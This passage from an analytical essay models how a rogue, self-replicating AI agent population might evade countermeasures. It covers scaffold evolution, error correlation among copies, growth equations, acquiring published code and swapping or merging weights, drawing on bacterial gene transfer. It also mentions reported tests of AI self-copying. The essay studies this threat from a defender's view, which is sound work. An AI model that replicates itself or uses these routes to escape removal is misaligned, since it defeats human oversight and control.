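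*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) merges the changes from two lineages of scaffolds that have learned to solve different tasks, and keeps the result only if it solves everything that either parent could. This is possible because scaffolds are made of text and code, which can be combined, whereas two useful mutations in different clonal bacteria would have to compete. The method added about 17 points on average across four benchmarks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues say they mean natural selection literally, although each benchmark's own checker decides which variants survive.

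How much a rogue population could improve its scaffolds depends partly on which model writes the changes. *HarnessBank* (2026) improved scaffolds for Qwen3.6-27B, a small model of the kind that might found a rogue population, by 9 to 15.4% in six areas, but a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the changes. *Evo²* (2026) is more relevant because GPT-5-mini both carried out the tasks and improved its own scaffold. It reached 48.3% on a set of SWE-bench tasks, while earlier methods with the same model reached at most 24.4%. In a separate test, further training of the weights raised the Polyglot score from 61.8 to 78.0%. The SWE-bench score rose from 46.0 to 51.0%, a gain that could more easily be due to chance.

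Some of these systems don't need an archive or many generations. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

Scaffold variants may also have complementary strengths. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the members of one population of evolved scaffolds around fixed models together solved 9 more of 60 tasks than the best member did alone. Part of this gain may reflect luck rather than useful standing variation, because if an agent solves a task one time in five, sixteen identical agents will almost certainly solve it at least once between them. Yan and colleagues then used records from the whole population to guide changes to individual agents, and reached 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot. A population that pools its experience can turn scattered successes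 into a change that later agents inherit.

### Shared weights and shared weaknesses

Different scaffolds protect a population only if they change how its agents fail. A scaffold that filters messages before the model reads them might block an attack, but one that only has better editing tools probably would not, because the message still reaches the same weights.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much the mistakes of identical copies overlap when they forecast together. The correlation between their errors was about 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. From this one can work out how many truly independent agents a group is worth:

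effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.70, forty copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and no number of copies could exceed 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. Accuracy was accordingly flat from 5 copies to 40. A mixture of two models, Llama and Qwen2.5, was equivalent to about 2.3 independent agents. Different models also share mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.40, so even a population in which every agent ran a different model would be equivalent to at most 2.5 independent agents.

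Different instructions can make copies of one model somewhat more varied. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that agents with different personas gave less similar answers and succeeded more often than agents with the same persona. Whether the personas were different or the same, adding agents made the answers more redundant.

The comparison between 0.70 and 0.40 is more trustworthy than either number alone, because both come from the same study. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies. These correlations are higher than the one for copies of one model, more likely because the measure includes bad luck that all forecasters share than because unrelated models are more alike. If two forecasters independently give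 an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are badly wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that apparent uniformity can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence.

Counting companies would be equally misleading as a measure of diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that the number of providers may overstate a system's diversity.

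Attacks bear more directly on the defender's problem than forecasting errors do. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different attacks it took to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. They then trained the models on the outputs of a shared "teacher", first DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus 4.6, and counted again.

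| Group | Before training | After the first teacher | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

One attack would be enough to defeat a group of exact copies that never choose words at random. In a third group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to defeat most of the group fell by 15%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only about 5%. So models can come to share weaknesses without each becoming much weaker. However, an attack that makes a model comply is different from a message that stops a rogue agent, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

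Further training does not necessarily remove old weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that attacks developed on a base model worked better against its fine-tuned versions than attacks developed on unrelated models did. A rogue population could train its copies in many different ways, and pass those changes on, while most of the copies stayed vulnerable to the same adversarial message.

### A worked example

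Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model of how a population of AI agents grows or shrinks. When agents work independently, it is

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where

- N is the number of active agents that can help to add more
- τ is the length of one attempt to add agents, which serves as the unit of time
- q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds
- κ is the average number of agents that a success adds
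- μ is the fraction of agents lost in each interval

The population grows if κq is greater than μ. Suppose κq is 0.3 and μ is 0.1, so the population grows by a fifth per interval. A countermeasure then raises μ to 0.5, but only for agents of the founder's type. Their number now falls by a fifth per interval, and if it starts at 10,000, it drops below one after about 42 intervals.

Now suppose 100 agents of another type are present and the countermeasure does not affect them. Their number keeps growing by a fifth per interval.

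| Interval | Founder's type | Unaffected type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 6 | 2,621 | 299 | 2,920 |
| 12 | 687 | 892 | 1,579 |
| 18 | 180 | 2,662 | 2,842 |
| 26 | 30 | 11,448 | 11,478 |

The unaffected agents are in the majority after 12 intervals, and by interval 26 the population is larger than it was at the start. For more than ten intervals, though, a defender who counted only the total would think the countermeasure was working.

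If the population doubled every three days before the countermeasure, as in the earlier examples, one interval lasts about 19 hours. At that rate, the unaffected type takes over in nine or ten days, and without that type the population lasts about a month.

Even one unaffected agent could have descendants that outnumber the founder's type after about 23 intervals, less than twice as long as 100 unaffected agents would take. But a single agent might be lost before it multiplied. If each success adds one agent, the chance of its line dying out is between one in four and one in three.

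The example goes beyond Crawley and Tanaka's model, which keeps the mix of agent types fixed, by applying the equation to each type separately. It also treats each interval as a single step. With continuous change, the founder's type lasts about 46 intervals instead of 42, but the takeover still comes at about interval 12. The example also assumes that the unaffected agents are as good at adding new agents as the founder's type, which may well be false.

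Cooperation could change the outcome more. In a second version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents work together and succeed more often in larger groups, which creates a critical size below which the population shrinks. This size is about 463 in one of their illustrations. If it were 2,000 in the worked example, losing the founder's agents could reduce the whole population below it, and the number of unaffected agents would start to fall as well. A population that relies on cooperation in large groups may therefore need a large unaffected minority to survive such a loss.

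### Adapting without inherited variation

In the example, the founder's agents never find a way around the countermeasure, which may be too pessimistic about agents that can reason. If one of them works out a fix, it can send it to all the others, and they can adopt it without reproducing. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had already shared discoveries on a message board.

Suppose such a fix arrives after ten intervals and brings μ back to 0.1. About 1,070 agents are left, and they pass 10,000 again by interval 23, three intervals sooner than the population that started with 100 unaffected agents. A quick fix can therefore help as much as standing variation, even in a population that had none when the attack began.

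The Darwin Gödel Machine makes this plausible, since its agents found useful changes in only 80 tries. But they had complete records of their failures and a score for every change. An agent stopped by a countermeasure may leave no record, and the survivors may not know why the others stopped responding. The search on SWE-bench also took about two weeks, by which time the founder's type in the example would have shrunk to fewer than 200 agents.

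Having many agents helps less than it might seem. The founder's agents work about 50,000 intervals in total before they die out. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the fix in each interval, they would find it about five times on average and would have less than a 1% chance of never finding it.

Copies of one model do not make independent attempts. Crawley and Tanaka fitted curves to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On a difficult software security test, the curves imply that 16 agents eliminated only 7 to 17% of one agent's failures, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. On difficult web searches, they eliminated 27 to 60%. These estimates are rough because they are based on only three group sizes, but they suggest that more copies help much less with some problems than with others.

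In the worst case, either every copy can find the fix or none can. If the founding model has a 50% chance of being able to find it, the population has a 50% chance of failing, whether it has a hundred agents or a million. Adding a second model with an independent 50% chance would cut the risk of failure to 25%.

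## Horizontal gene transfer and the comparison with AI

A bacterium can acquire a useful gene through horizontal gene transfer without waiting for a mutation, and some biologists expect AI agents to benefit similarly from published tools and code. However, foreign genes often harm the bacteria that take them up, and identical agents may all download the same tools and code.

### How bacteria acquire genes

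Spaulding and Fierst (2026), in *A compendium of horizontal gene transfers in Metazoa*, describe three ways in which bacteria acquire DNA from outside their own line of descent:

- transformation, in which a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, such as DNA left by a dead cell
- conjugation, in which a cell forms a bridge to another cell and passes DNA across it
- transduction, in which a virus carries DNA from one cell and injects it into another

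Conjugation is especially important in the spread of antibiotic resistance. Resistance genes often sit on plasmids, which are usually small loops of DNA that a cell copies separately from its main chromosome. *Microbiome ecology and antibiotic treatment failure* (Wheeler and Bakkeren, 2026) describes a plasmid with the gene for NDM-1, an enzyme that breaks down many common antibiotics. Researchers have found this plasmid in at least five kinds of gut bacteria. It also carries other resistance genes, so a single transfer can protect a cell against several drugs.

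Suppose a patient's gut contains harmless bacteria with this plasmid and disease-causing bacteria without it. Resistance could then spread as follows:

1. A harmless cell passes a copy of the plasmid to a disease-causing cell and keeps its own.
2. The patient takes an antibiotic, which kills the other disease-causing cells but not the one with the plasmid.
3. The survivor multiplies, and its descendants inherit the plasmid.

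The transfer happens before the patient takes the drug. Wheeler and Bakkeren cite evidence that plasmids pass between species even without antibiotics, so transfer can add to standing variation before a threat appears. Doctors may not notice the transfer, because the carriers cause no disease.

Gene transfer can greatly shorten the wait for a beneficial gene. In the earlier example, a population of 10,000 bacteria waited about 1,000 generations for a lasting beneficial mutation, because a beneficial mutation arose in only one newborn in a million. If one newborn in 10,000 received the same gene from a neighbour, the wait would fall to about ten generations. The gene would still need nearly 370 generations to spread if only the first recipient's descendants inherited it. Transfer speeds up the spread only if carriers keep passing the gene to unrelated cells.

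Animals acquire foreign genes much less often than bacteria do. Spaulding and Fierst suggest that this may be partly because eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body, so foreign DNA that enters a skin cell does not reach the offspring. AI agents are more like bacteria in this respect, because an agent can pass on anything it adds to its scaffold.

### The barriers

Conjugation requires cells to touch, so it is more likely where bacteria live densely, as in the gut, and between species that live in the same part of the body. But genes can also travel through intermediaries. *Reconstructing the Network of Horizontal Gene Exchange in Bacteria* (Sheinman, Stentella et al., 2026) looked for stretches of at least 1,000 DNA letters that are identical in different genera. Mutations break up such stretches over time, so a long match points to a recent transfer.

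About 5% of the DNA of *Escherichia*, the genus that includes *E. coli*, had a long match in any given genus in the comparison, and 0.39% had a match in all eight. If the matches had been independent, only about a billionth of the DNA would have matched in all eight. The pattern fitted a model in which many genes pass through a hub, an unidentified group of bacteria that exchanges DNA with all the others.

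Bacteria also defend themselves against foreign DNA, much of which comes from viruses. *Advancements in Technologies Targeting Horizontal Gene Transfer* describes systems that recognise this DNA, for example by a missing chemical mark. Some cut up the DNA, and others make the cell stop growing or die, which protects its neighbours. These defences work in the laboratory, but *Defense systems and horizontal gene transfer in bacteria* found that most of them were not associated with how fast bacteria gained genes over evolutionary time.

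Blocking a plasmid can even be worse for a cell than accepting it. *DNA defense systems become a fitness liability during plasmid conjugation* (Martinson, Song and Rubin, 2026) studied *E. coli* whose defences destroyed an incoming plasmid. Repeated attempts at transfer damaged these cells, which left more room for cells that carried the plasmid.

A cell that accepts a gene pays for it, because it spends energy copying the gene and making its protein. Resistance genes often slow their carriers' growth, so one would expect them to disappear when there is no antibiotic. Continued transfer can prevent this. Suppose carriers of a plasmid leave 5% fewer offspring than other cells. While carriers are rare, their share of the population changes each generation by a factor of about

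0.95 × (1 + b)

where b is the average number of new cells to which each carrier passes the plasmid. The plasmid spreads if b is more than about 0.053, or one successful transfer per carrier every 19 generations. A plasmid can therefore become common just because it transfers often, even if every carrier would grow faster without it.

A new gene may also fit poorly with the cell's existing genes. In *Evolutionary barriers to horizontal gene transfer in macrophage-associated Salmonella*, Bhatia, Acar Kirit and colleagues (2023) put 44 *E. coli* genes, one at a time, into *Salmonella*, a fairly close relative. They grew the altered bacteria in four environments that imitate conditions during an infection, including one with an antibiotic. Most of the genes were harmful. Their fitted curves imply that a typical gene lowered fitness by 14 to 23%, depending on the environment.

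Longer genes did more harm. The amount of protein the cell made from a gene also mattered, probably because proteins that work together must be present in the right proportions.

These figures may overstate the usual harm. Bhatia and colleagues left out genes known to move between species, and *Salmonella* already had its own versions of the genes they chose, so the new copies could provide little benefit. Even so, a gene can evidently harm a cell that already uses a very similar one.

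### The claim about AI

On 20 April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve by natural selection. The abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

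A rogue population belongs to the ecosystem scenario, since no one with authority controls its reproduction. A small-scale example is Tierra, a program from more than 30 years ago in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites evolved to skip the resource-intensive copying steps and take what they needed from nearby hosts. This shows that digital organisms can evolve to exploit code they do not carry. However, the parasites did not incorporate that code, so they still needed a host.

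The comparison with bacteria is about speed. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the press release for the paper, says that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks writes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that a language model could predict which function it needs to replicate and survive, then find code for it and incorporate that code. The code may already be on the internet, much as a resistance gene may already exist in another species.

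According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper also makes a comparison with cancer, because tumours can reuse developmental programs already in the patient's genome. The AI equivalent might be an agent that uses software already installed on its machine.

All this is a prediction, but programming agents already routinely install published packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, when they work for their users. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most systems that try to improve themselves without human help level off quickly. Published code could give such a system solutions that it would not have found alone.

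### Matching the parts

| Part | Bacteria | Agents that take tools and code |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Another bacterium, living or dead | Whoever published the code, or another agent |
| Carrier | Plasmid, virus or loose DNA | A downloaded file or package |
| Recipient | A cell | One agent's scaffold |
| Selection after uptake | Carriers leave more or fewer offspring | The agent keeps or deletes the code, and carriers then leave more or fewer copies |
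| Inheritance | Daughter cells usually receive the plasmid | New agents receive the code if the parent passes it on |

Every part of horizontal gene transfer has a counterpart in software, but the barriers are mostly lower. Contact is hardly a barrier, because any agent with an internet connection can reach the same public collections of code. These collections resemble the hub that Sheinman and colleagues inferred, except that their contents are listed and searchable.

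Poor fit should also cause less trouble than it does in horizontal gene transfer. Programmers write packages to work inside programs they have never seen, usually with instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved scaffold kept working when the researchers replaced the model inside it. New weights are likely to be harder to fit in than new tools.

Each extra tool's description uses up some of the limited amount of text that a model can read at once, but an agent can delete tools that do not help.

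Agents may be poorly defended against harmful code. A bacterium inherits its defences against foreign DNA, whereas an agent has to judge whether a stranger's code is safe. Some published packages contain malicious code, and an agent that installs one may pass it on to its copies. If agents share tools often enough, harmful code could spread among them for the same reason that the plasmid spreads despite reducing its carriers' offspring by 5%.

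Inheritance can be less reliable than copying a file. If a parent passes on only the name of a package, the new agent gets whichever version is available at the time, or none if the publisher has withdrawn it. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of their prompts, tools, adapters and merged models. These records would show whether an agent inherited a tool or acquired it, but rogue agents would have no reason to keep them.

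### Directed search and human donors

Bacteria take up DNA regardless of what the genes do, so if only one available gene in fifty would help, a cell that takes one up will usually be no better off, and often worse. An AI agent, by contrast, can read descriptions of fifty tools, try the promising ones on a sample task and keep the best.

This is a large advantage if the trial resembles the conditions in which the agent will need the tool. Bhatia and colleagues found that a gene's effect depended on the environment, and the same is probably true of code. For example, a tool that passes every test on an undisturbed machine may fail once defenders act.

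Tests can also miss rare failures, as Müller and colleagues warn about breeding, although an agent can at least read a stranger's code.

The donor also does not have to be a living lineage. Agents can draw on an enormous supply of software that people wrote for their own purposes, and it can stay online long after those people have lost interest in it. Resistance genes have a different history. Many antibiotics are the same as, or chemically similar to, substances that microbes make, so resistance genes are far older than medicine, and they work because they kept earlier carriers alive.

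Most published software has never had to help anything survive. Malware is an exception, since it has to last on machines whose owners want to remove it. Ordinary packages solve their users' problems, such as running a model with less memory, and a rogue population would have some of the same problems. The population would be much less likely to find a package that defeats a countermeasure defenders had just invented.

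### Selection after uptake

Selection can act on an agent's new tool or instruction even if no agent understands why it helps. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. The agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers, without memory or feedback, and did not know how they earned money.

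After each round, the researchers replaced any bankrupt agents. Each new agent received a rewritten version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude did the rewriting and had no information about what would pay. Each population went through 25 rounds, and the researchers ran ten populations under each of three sets of rules:

| Rule | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
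|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 5.1 |
| Charge for the length of answers | 37% | 10% | 1.3 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 6.7 |

Accuracy fell in the second market even though nobody rewarded mistakes. The model did better when it wrote more, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. An acquired tool could likewise spread because of one effect and bring another with it. The rise under random replacement could be due to chance, or the rewriting itself may have favoured more careful instructions.

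Selection also reduced the population's variety. When longer answers cost more money, the final population descended from a single founding agent in eight of the ten runs. As in a clonal population of bacteria, good instructions could spread only by displacing other agents' instructions. With horizontal transfer, an agent could copy one useful tool and keep the rest of its scaffold. The tool could then reach the whole population while other differences survived.

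Cadotte (2026) argues in *Evolutionary AI Control* that evidence of Darwinian evolution in a deployed population would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this in a laboratory market, but people wrote its rules. Critics of the *PNAS* paper emphasize that distinction.

### Boudry's objections

Boudry's main objection, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, is that humans still do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich agree that AI could be a grave danger if it went "feral", meaning that it reproduced without human supervision. But they think humans have so far domesticated AI, as they did dogs and crops. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes their view that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it.

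Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had answered that many people copy and modify open-weight models, so the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. On this view, even a criminal who selects models for their hacking ability is a breeder.

Boudry may well be right about today's AI, but this part of the dispute concerns how near the danger is. It does not affect what a rogue population could acquire once it existed, because no authorised person would then control its reproduction. Boudry finds it plausible that such a population will eventually arise, by accident or through malice.

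Boudry's account of selfishness is more relevant to acquisition. Boudry argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, and does not follow from ability. Chess computers, for example, have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

An agent that searches for the code it needs is not evolving blindly. If Boudry is right, acquisition could make a rogue population more capable within days without making it more selfish. But a founding model that already copies itself and resists removal could become more dangerous without new drives.

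The other objection is that malware and the defenses against it have adapted to each other for decades, and defenders have prevented a catastrophe without eliminating malware. Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". They have circulated since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and some rewrite their own code. Boudry expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which docile AI systems help to hunt it down.

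This objection is relevant to acquisition because malware has long gained new functions and defenders have coped. But human programmers wrote most of those functions. Malware that rewrites itself mainly changes its appearance, without identifying functions it lacks. The record is therefore weaker evidence about agents that can look for missing functions themselves.

A permanent arms race would also be worse for defenders than what the founder effect seems to offer, which is a chance to remove all the agents through one shared weakness. If the agents keep adapting for decades, defenders will have lost that chance, even if the agents never cause a catastrophe.

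Both sides accept that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistance. This hardly applies to exact copies, but it could apply if some agents acquired new weights from outside and came to differ in ways that selection could favour.

### The July reply

Müller and colleagues answered Boudry in July 2026. They invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities, including replication. They also cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without an explicit request and in another by exploiting vulnerable machines.

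These points concern how soon an ecosystem scenario could begin and whether governments should act first. Neither the reply nor Boudry's essay discusses gene transfer, so the exchange did little to test the comparison with AI.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Boudry also says that people bred dogs for millennia by outward traits alone, without understanding their genes. Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

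Müller and colleagues asked in *PNAS* whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, whereas AI has only been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant the possible routes to new animal-borne diseases were known in advance and stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry's objection still applies to the comparison between acquired code and resistance genes, because most published code has no long history of selection in the wild either.

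### What identical agents would take

Bacteria show that a population can gain a complicated function in one step, from donors that are not its close relatives. Nothing about this depends on cells, so software agents could probably do it too. Bacteria do not choose the genes they take up, so they provide little evidence about how often an acquired tool would help an agent. Computer scientists would need to determine how fast agents could find and install something useful, and whether defenders would notice.

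The comparison may also suggest more variety than AI populations would have. Different strains of *E. coli* often use different genes, partly because they have been exposed to different DNA. Agents with the same weights and the same problem would tend to search with similar words, rank the results in a similar order and install the same package. In Tanaka's naming experiment, large groups of copies kept making the same choice, which is consistent with this.

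Suppose a thousand agents need a tool and ten suitable ones exist. If the agents chose at random, a flaw in any one tool would affect about a hundred of them. If they all chose the best-known tool, acquiring it would make them more capable but no more varied, and a flaw in it would affect all thousand.

New tools also leave the founder's weights unchanged. To remove a weakness in the weights, the agents would have to change or replace them.

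## Whether new weights are a transfer, a merger or a replacement

A bacterium that takes up a plasmid gains some genes and keeps the thousands it already had, so its descendants clearly belong to the same lineage. An agent that loads a different model exchanges billions of weights at once, and those weights produce nearly all of its behaviour. How the agent uses the new weights determines whether the result still descends from the founding model and whether the population becomes more varied.

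### Four ways to use another model's weights

Adding an adapter changes an agent least and is the closest match to acquiring a plasmid. The founder's weights stay in place, and new agents can inherit the adapter along with them. The population becomes more varied if different agents add different adapters, but all still run the same base model, and attacks on a base model tend to work on modified versions of it.

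An agent could instead use a second model as a tool for jobs such as translating a document or checking code. The founder's weights would still determine what the agent asks for and what it does with the answer. The agent would gain skills but keep the founder's weaknesses, unless the second model filtered the agent's incoming messages.

The change is much larger if the agent starts the new weights with its own notes and instructions, then shuts down the old weights. The new agent has its predecessor's knowledge in writing, but it computes its responses from different weights, so a message that could stop its predecessor may have no effect on it.

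The agent could also run the new weights with instructions written for them and pass on nothing of its own. A biologist would call the new agent an immigrant. The old agent causes it to exist but is not its ancestor, just as a bird that carries a seed to an island is not the parent of the plant that grows there.

| What the agent does | What its copies inherit | Do they descend from the founder? | Does variation rise? |
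|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an adapter | Founder's weights and scaffold, plus the adapter | Yes | A little, if agents choose different adapters |
| Calls a second model as a tool | Founder's weights and scaffold, plus the second model or its address | Yes | In skills, but hardly in weaknesses |
| Runs new weights with old notes and instructions | New weights and the founder's text | Only through the text | Yes, unless all agents switch to the same model |
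| Runs new weights with new instructions | New weights and new text | No | Yes, unless all agents switch to the same model |

All four kinds of agent belong to the rogue population, whatever their ancestry, but ancestry still helps defenders predict which agents share a weakness.

None of these methods merges the founder's weights with those of another complete model, the way sexual reproduction combines the genes of two parents. People do merge models this way, but it works well only when the models are closely related.

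### Why weights do not mix freely

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their corresponding weights, so that 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other become 0.3. According to Song and Zheng's (2026) survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the models need the same architecture, meaning the same number, size and arrangement of layers, because otherwise many weights have no counterpart to average with. They should also have started from the same pretrained model, which Song and Zheng consider the most important factor in whether averaging works.

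Two small networks show why a common ancestor matters when weights are averaged. Network A has two inputs, x and y, and two internal units. Unit 1 passes on x, unit 2 passes on y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In network B the units are swapped, so unit 1 passes on y, unit 2 passes on x, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both networks compute x − y. If we average their weights, each unit computes (x + y)/2. Each unit's output weight is +1 in one network and −1 in the other, so these average to zero and the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

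Nothing makes two separately trained networks arrange their units in the same order. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, all of which can produce the same behaviour, and a network with L such layers has (n!)^L. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million orders, and the layers of a language model have thousands of units.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, usually moves a model's weights only slightly. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore keep its order, and averaging combines units that do similar things. Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage:

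extra error ≤ (K/8) × d²

Here the extra error is the merged model's error minus the average error of its two parents, d is the distance between the parents' weights, and K measures how sharply the error can curve between them. If two fine-tuned models are a tenth as far apart as two unrelated ones, the limit on the extra error is a hundred times lower.

*Model Merging* (2026) notes that models trained from different random starting points are hard to connect even when they learned the same task, whereas simple averaging of fine-tuned versions of the same model is common in industry. *MERGE³* (2025) used 27 models from a public hub, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, because merging arbitrary models was not feasible.

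Adapters have similar limits. For each table of weights W that it changes, a common kind of adapter stores two much smaller tables, B and A, and the agent uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. B could be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. If W has a different size in another model, the agent cannot do the addition. If the size happens to match, it can, but the adapter will be adjusting units that do something else.

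Merging is a poor way to escape the founder effect because the models that merge most easily with the founding model are its relatives, which are also the most likely to share its weaknesses.

### The barrier in DNA

Bacteria have a similar problem with homologous recombination, in which a cell replaces part of its own DNA with a similar stretch from another cell. *Core genes can have higher recombination rates than accessory genes* cites experiments in many species showing that this becomes rarer as the sequences diverge. *Whole genome phylogenies reflect the distributions of recombination rates* cites an estimate that every 1% of divergence roughly halves the efficiency. At that rate, two strains that differ by 3% would recombine about an eighth as efficiently as identical ones.

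The DNA of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* differs by about 20%. *Speciation of Genes and Genomes* reports that they recombine with each other at least 10,000 times less often than with their own kind. Much of this barrier comes from mismatch repair, a system that corrects badly paired DNA. When this system doesn't work in the receiving cell, recombination between the two species becomes almost as common as recombination within one.

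The two bacteria have their genes in largely the same order, so a matching stretch of DNA fits once the repair system stops interfering. Unrelated models have no shared order, and removing a safeguard would not create one, so someone first has to work out which parts correspond.

Bacteria can also avoid the barrier by taking up a plasmid, which does not have to match anything on the chromosome. Published tools are like plasmids in this way, but merging weights is closer to homologous recombination.

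### Merging unlike models

Several groups tried in 2026 to merge models that differ in size or family. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, look for the missing correspondence between units:

1. They run both models on the same small set of texts and record how strongly each unit responds.
2. They match units whose responses rise and fall together.
3. They use the matches to translate the donor's weights into the recipient's layout.
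4. They blend the translated weights into the recipient's most active units and leave the others alone.

The recipient keeps its architecture and can be trained further afterwards. Cui and colleagues report consistent improvements in languages with little training data, including Cantonese and Thai.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, transfer skills between model families using adapters instead of whole models. They train a small network that takes adapters made for Qwen models as input and predicts corrections to an adapter made for a Llama model. On six tests of extracting information from text, the corrected adapter averaged 71.4 points out of 100, compared with 67.6 for the best ordinary merge of adapters that were all made for Llama. Training Llama directly on each task gave an average of 78.4, so moving skills between families still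 lost a good deal of performance. The method also needs some training data from the tasks.

In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen models of different sizes without matching their units. They padded the smaller model with zeros and neutral layers to the size of the larger one, then averaged the two. In three pairs, the best mixture beat the better parent by 1.0 to 2.7 points on average across 16 tests, but only when one parent contributed less than about a tenth, and more balanced mixtures collapsed.

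Part of the gain from merging has little to do with the other model. Fan and colleagues cut a 32-billion-weight Qwen model down to the size of a 3-billion-weight one, then mixed a small amount of the result into the smaller model. The small model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 65.7% to 70.3%. Adding random noise of a similar size raised the score to 68.1%, about half the gain. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the merge did far better than noise, so the merge probably transferred something useful. All the models came from the Qwen family, which may have made them unusually compatible.

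*Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026) extends this kind of merging to specialist models, such as those built to rank search results or write code. Its method projects them into a single small Qwen model without further training.

In all of this work one model remains the recipient, with its own architecture and most of its own weights. This is more like taking up a few genes than having two parents. It may improve the recipient's skills, but a model that keeps more than nine-tenths of the founder's contribution would probably keep most of the founder's weaknesses too. Fan and colleagues leave robustness and safety to future work, and warn that merged models may inherit unsafe behaviour from their sources. A rogue agent could get another model's abilities more simply by running that model whole.

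### A tumour with borrowed mitochondria

Running another model whole raises the question of descent most sharply. Canine transmissible venereal tumour, a cancer that spreads between dogs when living cells pass from one to the other during mating, raises it almost as sharply. Every case descends from the cells of one dog, so the tumour is a clone that has outlived its founder by thousands of years. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts its origin at about 11,000 years ago, and later studies put it at several thousand.

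The mitochondria in this transmissible dog cancer have a different history from the nucleus. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have their own DNA, about 17,000 letters long, compared with some 2.4 billion in a dog's nucleus. *Recurrent horizontal transfer identifies mitochondrial positive selection in a transmissible cancer* (Strakova, Nicholls and colleagues, 2020) compared family trees built from the nuclear and mitochondrial DNA of 539 tumours from 43 countries. Disagreements between the trees revealed 19 occasions on which a tumour had captured mitochondria from a dog it was infecting.

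Eleven of these involved the same mitochondrial type, A1d1a, and in ten of them it had completely replaced the earlier type. The captured DNA had gained only 0.59 new mutations on average. At the estimated rate of about 0.02 a year, that dates the captures to roughly 30 years ago.

Strakova and colleagues suspect that A1d1a recurs because it copies itself more effectively inside the cell. It need not help the tumour, and tumours with A1d1a made 39% less RNA from their mitochondrial genes. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that capture benefits a clone by replacing mitochondria damaged by mutations that the clone cannot otherwise remove. That could explain why captures happen, but not why A1d1a accounts for more than half of them.

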